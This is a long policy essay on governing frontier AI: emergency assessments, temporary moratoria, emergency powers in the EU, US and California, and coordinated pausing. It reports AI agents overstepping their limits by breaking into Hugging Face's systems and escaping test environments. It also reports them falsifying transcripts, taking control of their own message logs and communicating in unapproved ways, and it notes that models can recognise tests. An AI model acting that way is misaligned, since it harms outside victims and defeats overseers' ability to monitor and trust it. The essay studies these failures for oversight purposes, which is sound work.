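Rules that can change at short notice make planning difficult. A developer may spend months training a model and then find that it needs different tests or falls under a different threshold. Aviation regulators limit this problem by generally holding an applicant to the standards in force on the day it applied. An application for a large airliner stays valid for five years, although the FAA can still add special conditions. Five years would be far too long for AI, but a developer could reasonably expect the ordinary rules to stay the same throughout a training run.

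False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose that one of the six assumptions fails every two years on average, that checkers test each assumption monthly and catch 90% of failures, and that each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The 72 checks in a year would produce about 3.6 false alarms and 0.45 real ones, so only one alarm in nine would be real. If the regulator acted only when two independent checks agreed, false alarms would drop to 0.18 a year and about 69% of alarms would be real, but it would miss 19% of failures instead of 10%. Requiring two checks makes more sense if an alarm triggers an automatic ban than if it triggers a quick investigation, because a mistaken ban does more harm.

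Each revision also gives companies a chance to lobby, and the companies affected have more money and technical knowledge than anyone else involved. A regulator that can tighten rules quickly can usually loosen them quickly too. The NRC estimates that its whole package of proposed changes would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Its case for allowing better computer models is sound, but savings on that scale give the industry good reason to press for more.

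The problem is worse when companies revise their own rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds between risk reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's later report, its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger more precisely, but a model that provides significant uplift would seem to have met the old threshold.

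The NRC's principle of applying the same method before and after a change suggests a partial remedy. A company or regulator that changes a threshold could report results under both the old and new wording for at least one cycle, and explain any model that fails under the old wording but passes under the new. An outside body could then judge whether the revision corrected a mistake or just removed an obstacle. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an external audit of the company's risk reports, is a candidate for this role. The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet asked for an audit.

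## Emergency assessment: what it must find out, and how quickly

While a regulator is revising its rules, someone may still have to decide what to do about a particular system this week. An emergency assessment is a time-limited investigation of a system that the ordinary framework cannot judge, made to support an immediate decision. Nobody can establish in a few weeks that such a system is safe, but assessors may be able to answer three narrower questions:

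- Which assumptions behind the usual tests have failed?
- What is the worst harm the system could credibly do in the coming weeks?
- Can temporary safeguards contain that harm?

Suppose a developer connects a thousand copies of a model that passed its tests when only one copy was running. Assessors would first ask whether the copies do things together that they don't do alone, which computers and accounts they can reach, and whether limiting each group to ten copies would prevent the worst outcomes. They could leave questions such as political bias for later.

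### Routine tests, incident investigations and audits

Developers run routine tests because a product is nearly ready, and they already agree on what the results mean. An emergency assessment starts because somebody has good reason to doubt those tests, which could happen during training or a year after release. If it happens just before a launch, the assessment might have to fit into the 30 days of early access that the American scheme allows.

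An emergency assessment is concerned with what could happen next and may begin before anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident investigation covers what has already happened and why. The two overlap because the right safeguard often depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that one bad action does not prove a model has bad aims, since it may have acted for harmless reasons. If a model broke a rule through confusion, a simple filter on its commands might be enough, but a model that broke the rule deliberately would find a way around the filter.

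Auditors compare a company's conduct with a standard. Under an Illinois law passed in July 2026, they measure AI companies against the companies' own promises, according to Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. A company could pass such an audit by running every test it had promised, even if the tests no longer measured the danger. Auditing is also at an early stage. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that there are no common standards for AI safety audits, and that auditors can usually reach a model only through the public interface that customers use.

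### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The closest thing so far to an emergency assessment came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports their findings and describes the arrangements in unusual detail.

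The report appeared seven weeks after the main attack began on 8 July. The attack ended around 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI, as a customer, had asked whether OpenAI's data was affected. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms nine days later, and the report was published four weeks after that. Faster analysis would have shortened only the last of these delays. OpenAI could have avoided most of the nine days by agreeing on terms with an investigator in advance.

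The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. They therefore learned a good deal about one failed assumption, that assessors should examine a single model. The agreement did not cover the worst credible harm or whether safeguards could contain it, the two questions a regulator would most urgently need answered.

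Shortly before the visits, METR published its view of what such investigators need. The Decoder summarises it in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares METR's view with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model that did most of the damage |
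| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
| Ideally, to retrain models without parts of the data | Nothing |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

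The transcripts also came in stages. For the first two visits the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that the selection might be incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to see a much larger set, which a company with something to hide could have withheld. To check the new set, they took 100 random messages that the agents had sent and searched the set for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They revised their report substantially after each visit.

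Nobody could have read all this material. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a hundred years of full-time work. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They sometimes took a long time to notice its mistakes, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. METR saw no sign that the model was lying in its analysis, but was not confident that investigators would have caught a lie. An emergency assessor could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the work.

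OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from the places it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the problem will recur as long as investigators need an invitation.

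METR wants investigations like this to become standard practice. It proposes that developers systematically record incidents in which agents act against their users' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 incidents at several companies. METR expects a full inquiry into causes to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower initial inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

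### A possible procedure

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a different model, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that the NTSB can compel evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. They found no American agency with both the legal mandate and the expertise to do the same for AI.

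The procedure below combines parts of both models. Steps marked "new" are suggestions that nobody appears to have tried with AI.

| Step | Time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised body calls the assessment | Day 0 | The NTSB, but new for AI without the developer's consent |
| The developer preserves records and copies of the model | First hours | The NTSB, and partly OpenAI |
| Assessors get access to the model, its training history and staff | Day 2 | Partly OpenAI, but new for training history |
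| First report: should anyone restrict the system's use? | Day 7 | METR's proposal for a quick first inquiry, but new as a basis for restrictions |
| Second report: results of a new test, checked against cases with known answers | Week 6 | Some of METR's checks at OpenAI, but new as a requirement |
| Published decision: clear, clear with conditions, or hold | Week 7 | METR's published report, but the three outcomes are new |

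A regulator should be able to open an emergency assessment on its own initiative, and a developer should be able to ask for one. Embedded evaluators and official expert panels may hear of a problem first, so they could have the right to request an assessment and get an answer within two days. In 2026, outsiders could only ask for an investigation. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders wrote to the administration after the Hugging Face incident to request an independent one.

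Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clear triggers, which would protect companies from constant inquiries. One trigger could be evidence that refutes an assumption recorded in a register. Another could be a serious incident that existing tests gave no reason to expect.

**Preserving the evidence.** The developer should keep the model's weights, saved copies from earlier stages of training, transcripts and computer logs. Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators may be examining a system that can alter the records. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. The agents had also gained control of the computers holding their messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed anything important, but could not rule it out. The developer should therefore store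 copies where neither the agents nor the product team can reach them. Victims' records are useful too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs.

Assessors need to run the model in an isolated environment, even if the developer has withdrawn it from everyone else. They also need its earlier versions, to find out when a behaviour first appeared, and access to staff who can explain what changed. A review of documents alone is much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

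A model's design can also limit how much investigators learn from access to it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI warning that changes to its models could make the same investigation harder in future. The investigators had relied on reading the agents' reasoning, so they would learn less in the same six days about a model that wrote down less of its reasoning.

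When assessors write their first report after a week, they will rarely know why a system behaved as it did. They should therefore recommend safeguards that would work whether the cause was confusion or deliberate misbehaviour, such as cutting the system off from the internet, limiting the number of connected agents or stopping its use for certain tasks. American regulators similarly recommended pausing a vaccine in 2021 while they studied a few worrying cases. The report should also state what evidence would change the recommendation, because the first data may be as incomplete as OpenAI's first 285 transcripts.

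For the second report, assessors should have built a test by week six that does not depend on the failed assumption. If the old test examined one agent, the new one might put a large group of agents in a simulated company and record what they do. Six weeks is a tight schedule, since the OpenAI investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication even though it did not have to produce a new test.

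**The decision.** "Clear" would mean that the new test works and the system passed it, so the ordinary rules apply again. "Clear with conditions" would allow limited use until a stated date, for instance with small groups of agents and no access to outside networks. "Hold" would stop the activity until the developer met stated conditions. The assessors, not the developer, should have the final say on what to remove from the published version, except in narrow categories such as unrepaired security flaws. Chris Painter, now METR's president, appeared before a Senate subcommittee five weeks after the OpenAI report. Painter's written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. They will get few such facts if only the company can read the assessors' report.

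### What a short series of trials can show

Suppose assessors run a system 300 times and it never does anything dangerous. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

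p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the assessors would probably have seen at least one failure.

One percent is a high failure rate for a popular product. A system that handled a million tasks a day could fail 10,000 of them and still be consistent with the result. Rarer failures can matter too. A system that misbehaved in 0.06% of tasks, as Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, would have an 83% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

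More trials help, at a price. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, assessors would need 30,000 clean trials. At $10 each, roughly what the AI Security Institute paid for a long attempt at a hacking task, this would cost $300,000. That is affordable for a government, though finding 30,000 suitable tasks might not be. Repeating ten tasks 30 times each does not count as 300 independent trials if failure depends mainly on the task. In the worst case it amounts to only ten, and the bound is then about 26%. (The exact formula gives 26% for ten trials, while the shortcut gives 30%.)

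Groups of agents make this worse. About 1,200 agents were in contact with one another before and during the attack on Hugging Face, so they count as closer to one trial than to 1,200. To get 300 independent trials of a group of 1,000 agents, assessors would have to run 300,000 agents, which would cost $3 million at $10 per run.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose they represent 98% of what people do with the system, and the other 2% is of a new kind that the testers did not think of. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as

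0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%

because the new uses might fail every time. No number of further trials of the old kind could bring this bound below 2%. A paradigm shift makes the unknown share larger, and nobody can calculate it from the trials themselves. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, and Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are getting better at recognising them.

Assessors can learn what a new test might miss by trying it on cases with known answers. They could use an earlier model that has already misbehaved, or train one to misbehave on purpose. The OpenAI investigators learned that their automated search for falsified transcripts was incomplete because it found 96 but missed several they had discovered in other ways. They inferred that the true number was somewhat higher.

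The 3/n rule also applies to these checks. A test that detects all of 30 known dangerous cases could still miss about 10% of similar ones, and a test that detects all of 10 could miss about a quarter. A second report based on three or four known cases would therefore be weak evidence, even if the test detected them all.

### The shortage of people

METR had only 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted a team many times larger and said that METR could raise the money but could not find the people. METR's list of announcements, *Updates*, supports her claim about money, since it shows that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. In May, in remarks quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, Barnes had said that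 METR and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough or run all the assessments that companies and governments requested.

New laws will increase the demand for assessors. A Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, on top of yearly audits, as Irwin reports. California has enacted two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP. A bill in Congress would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). These regimes would draw on the same few specialists. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. An emergency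 would take some of these people away from other assessments, unless a government paid to keep a reserve team on standby.

AI can help less with this shortage than one might expect. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a new test is the most important part of the second report, so for now people will have to do most of that work.

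New tests also take time to develop. In a 2026 job advertisement, METR said its best-known measurement, which estimates how long a task models can complete, was close to saturation. It expected to be running a replacement over the following 6 to 18 months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. An emergency test can be much cruder, because it only has to check one assumption about one system. But a regulator that waits for an emergency before designing any tests will probably miss a six-week deadline. It could prepare simulated companies, groups of test agents and known dangerous models in advance, much as laboratories keep reference samples.

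Emergency assessors need money mainly for computing power. OpenAI gave its investigators $400,000 of credits, which covered six days of work, and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Outside testers more often share a single connection with strict usage limits, according to Axios. METR relies on donations and refuses any from employees of leading AI companies, but this does not make it independent of those companies for computing. A government could provide the computing itself, or require the developer to supply it and let the assessors decide how to use it.

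Access also creates a security problem, because assessors who hold unreleased models or details of new training methods become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Working on the developer's premises would be safer, but assessors would then depend on the developer for equipment and data.

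Some evaluators think it is better to test models during training. METR had already argued in January 2025 that tests before release were not enough. The Hugging Face case supports this view. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been communicating in unapproved ways during training since May, two months before the attack. Regular tests during training would have given the company a chance to notice this while it was still a minor oddity. Emergency assessments would still be needed, because tests during training also rest on assumptions that a new method can break. But regular tests would leave records of how the model had changed, which the OpenAI investigators lacked.

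### The risk of false assurance

Critics can object that a hurried assessment is worse than none, because an official report carries authority even if the assessors had only six weeks, incomplete data and a new test. Most people will remember the verdict and not these limits, and a company could quote "clear with conditions" in its advertising.

The usual defence of a hurried assessment is that someone has to decide anyway. Without one, the developer or a minister will choose with less information, and the system may stay in use because nobody has stopped it. The strength of this defence depends on what would have happened without the assessment. Suppose that 20 of 100 such systems are dangerous, and that a hurried test identifies 12 of the 20 and never flags a safe one. If all 100 would otherwise have stayed in use, the test removes 12 dangerous systems and does no harm. If all 100 would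 otherwise have been on hold, it releases eight dangerous systems along with the 80 safe ones.

The first report should therefore be able to impose restrictions but not lift them. Assessors may find one serious danger in a week, but they can hardly show in that time that there are none. Only the second report, based on a test that has detected known dangerous cases, should be able to clear a system. Developers would object that this makes it easier to stop a product than to restart it, and they would have a point, because some harmless systems would be out of use for weeks. The rule would be hard to defend if assessors regularly missed their deadlines, so the shortage of assessors is a problem for developers as well as regulators.

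## Temporary moratoria: forms, legal powers and conditions for ending

An emergency assessment can end with an order to pause one system. If several developers relied on the same failed assumption, that order leaves the danger in place at the others. A temporary moratorium is a binding pause on a whole class of developers or systems that lasts for a stated period or until stated conditions are met.

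Suppose regulators learn that tests of single AI agents do not predict what large groups of agents will do. Under a temporary moratorium lasting 60 days, no developer could run more than 100 connected agents outside a sealed test environment. A ban would impose the same rule with no end date. A licence requirement would let each developer apply for permission to run large groups, but developers would still have to apply years later, even once everyone understood the danger. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, calls for a plan with certification procedures and licensing requirements for advanced AI.

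In a staged release, the developer would offer large groups of agents to a few chosen customers first. Regulators could also slow the pace, for instance by letting each developer add 50 agents a month. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a Californian proposal for AI "speed limits", which would slow progress rather than stop it. In practice, these categories can overlap. A moratorium becomes a ban if officials keep renewing it, and a staged release that never gets past its first stage is a ban for all other customers.

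### Six choices

A call to "pause AI" leaves almost all the terms of a moratorium undecided. Its drafters must decide which activities stop, whom the order binds, what triggers it, how long it lasts, who must prove what for it to end, and what happens if the time runs out before that is proved.

Stopping public release protects customers, but not outsiders harmed by a model that is still inside the company, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Stopping internal deployment addresses more of that danger and keeps a new model from helping to build its successor. Stopping training is the most restrictive option. It is also the most expensive, because costly chips stand idle unless the developer has other work for them. A regulator could also cut off only some users, such as the general public, while letting hospitals keep using the model to find flaws in their own software.

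Whom a moratorium binds should depend on which assumption failed. A moratorium on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026. If the problem is large groups of agents, the moratorium should cover anyone who runs them, including customers who build them on a rented model.

Evidence of danger, such as an attack, can trigger a moratorium, and so can evidence that nobody can currently judge the danger, such as a refuted assumption. The moratorium's length should then depend on how long it takes to get the missing evidence. An emergency assessment on the schedule suggested earlier takes about seven weeks, so a 30-day moratorium would end before the results arrived, while a year-long one would give people little reason to hurry.

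The burden of proof is harder to settle. If developers must prove that their systems are safe, the moratorium may never end, because nobody can prove that in a few months. If the regulator must prove that the systems are dangerous, the moratorium may end at once, because the test that could reveal the danger does not exist yet. A workable exit condition requires less than proof, for instance that a new test has detected known dangerous cases and that the developer's system has passed it.

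American merger law handles the end of a waiting period well. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, so the companies gain nothing by withholding documents. Officials who still object must go to court. Otherwise the merger can go ahead, which prevents the agency from blocking it through inaction.

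### Provisional measures in international law

Governments already restrict products provisionally when they lack evidence, and trade law sets conditions for doing so. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires a country to base its restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows an exception, and WTO judges have interpreted it as setting four conditions. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must base its measure on the relevant information it has. It must then seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time.

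These conditions have decided disputes at the WTO. Japan required separate pest-control tests for each variety of certain imported fruits, and in 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that it had neither looked for the right evidence nor reviewed the rule in reasonable time. The judges held that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how hard the missing evidence is to get. In a 2003 case about apples, they distinguished insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Experts can remain uncertain after hundreds of studies, but evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk.

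A 2008 case about hormones in beef comes closest to the problem of outdated AI tests. The Appellate Body held that evidence that was once sufficient could become insufficient, and that requiring a paradigm shift in the science to show this would be too inflexible. New evidence from a qualified and respected source was enough if it cast doubt on whether the older evidence still allowed an objective assessment. An AI regulator with good evidence that a test no longer works for a new kind of system would be in much the same position.

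The SPS agreement does not apply to AI, but its conditions would suit an AI moratorium well. They would require someone to try to build a better test during the moratorium.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in 2024. Article 16(4) requires each country that joins to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article does not require countries to impose any of these measures. Because it covers uses of AI, such as a particular kind of surveillance, it fits poorly with a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it. The convention also largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the values the convention protects. It sets no duration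 for a moratorium and no conditions for ending one.

### Who can order a stop in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after a Commission evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

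These powers are substantial, but they do not let the Commission order a moratorium in the strict sense. The Commission acts against one provider at a time, so it would need a separate procedure for each company that relied on a failed assumption. The Act sets no standard length for a restriction and does not specify what a provider must show to have it lifted. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies to models on the market, and would not obviously stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

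That limit is already in dispute. The Act's exemption for research and development before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. By October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies broke out of test environments. The Next Web reported that some lawyers consider such testing exempt.

The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. This weakens the opposing argument that agents attacking a real company are operating in the real world. A better argument may be that one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI had begun releasing in June. The research exemption fits an unreleased model much better than one that customers already use.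 If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a model after release but has little power before then, when the Hugging Face attack took place.

### Who can order a stop in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 offers the government 30 days of early access to a model but no power to extend that period. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump shelved it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. It is unclear what should happen if, after 30 days, officials have not finished testing or still disagree with the developer about a fix. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

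The order could also let officials and a developer agree to keep a model within a small group indefinitely. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define the "trusted partners" who get a model after the 30 days, or limit how long they may have exclusive access. Just Security also notes that the order invokes no statute, and argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that had no statutory basis.

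The government has a stronger power in export controls. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, which in effect removed them from public use. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual public-notice requirements and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Officials can therefore act within days, but they do not have to publish a trigger, a time limit or an exit condition. Export controls were designed to control what goes abroad, so they are awkward to use against a model that is dangerous inside its developer's offices.

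The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two measures together amount to licensing. The order rules out a mandatory licence, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has good reason to agree when officials ask it to delay a launch. The think tank, a frequent critic of the Trump administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can decide who gets a model, and when, under unpublished rules. It wants Congress to consider a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to override the decision.

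Neither the order nor export controls would do much about open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can switch off its own service, but it cannot retrieve downloaded copies. A moratorium would therefore have little chance of working unless it took effect before a model's release. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating such models.

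### The proposals of autumn 2026

Several American politicians proposed clearer emergency powers after the summer's incidents. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

California followed with a broader plan. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which he published on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the plan would let the state order an immediate AI shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. Companies would have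 to prepare verified shutdown procedures in advance. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself.

A day later, three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the wording.

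The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, began as a bill on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a comparison in the trade publication Bureau of AI, reports that an updated version would create an Office of AI Security, guarantee embedded access for independent verifiers and introduce civil penalties for near misses. These provisions could help officials notice when an assumption no longer holds, but the comparison finds emergency authority only in the California plan and the SAFE AI Act.

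Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

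Amodei has separately proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The table compares the proposals using their sponsors' announcements or, for Anthropic's draft, press reports.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: shutdown | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Not given | Not given |
| California: cap on self-improvement | Not given | Not given | Not given |
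| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not given | Not given |
| Updated FRONTIER Act | No emergency stop described | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above a stated level of harm | Not reported | Not reported |
| Amodei's wait | A new model is ready | 60 to 90 days | The passage of time |

Only Amodei's wait has a stated length. It is also the only one that would start without evidence of danger, because every new model would trigger it. But a waiting period alone ends on schedule, whatever anyone has learned by then. Developers and outside testers would also need a list of questions to answer during those weeks and a rule for what happens if the answers are bad.

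Anthropic's draft has the most precise trigger, but as reported, it specifies the size of the harm and not how likely the harm must be. A judge would have to decide whether a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths counts as an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic told Politico, which published the draft, that the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June.

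The more serious problem is that the emergency powers all require someone to foresee the danger, and a test that is no longer valid won't reveal it. In July, a regulator with evidence that single-agent tests were useless for groups of agents could not have met any of these triggers until the groups did something alarming.

Bureau of AI points out that a shutdown order, whatever triggers it, is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out which other services depend on the model. If hospitals use the model to monitor patients, for instance, switching it off without warning could cause some of the harm the order was meant to prevent.

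California's plan also raises the question of whether a state should have such powers at all. The state has a strong practical claim because, according to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are Californian. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act instead, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. The SAFE AI Act would let states set stronger rules, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Newsom is about to leave office, but Bureau of AI reports that his successor intends to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

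Another Californian proposal, a ballot measure, comes closer to defining its limits. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it would let a state commission delay increases in AI capability, but only in limited circumstances and within specified timelines. The commission could also issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. Separating the two powers is sensible, since an official who wants a few more weeks of testing should not have to claim that a catastrophe is imminent.

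### Coordinated pausing

Developers could also stop without an order. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme for this. Developers or outside testers first check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and pause similar work too. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

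The pause would cover more than training. Alaga and Schuett would also have developers stop releasing similar models and publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already in use. They were less sure whether developers should stop the research altogether. They would not let participants release the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, companies pause because of public pressure. In another, they sign an agreement to pause; in a third, they hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model fails; and in the last, the law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett did not define how dangerous a result must be to start a pause, or which models count as "similar". Similarity might depend on design, size, training data or compute, and companies would have strong reasons to argue that their model was different.

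A small calculation with invented figures shows the scheme's main strength and two of its weaknesses. Suppose that five developers are about to create the same danger, and that each one's tests have a 60% chance of detecting it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that at least one developer detects the danger is

1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%

Since one detection pauses everyone, the group is much better protected than any single company. But the risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If the five developers together test 20 models a year and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken pause is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold for this reason. The tests may also share an assumption. If there is a 30% chance that this assumption is false and makes all five developers' tests miss the danger, the chance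 of detection falls from 99% to 69%. Sharing test results would not correct this, so developers would also need to tell one another when they discover that a test no longer works.

### The antitrust problem

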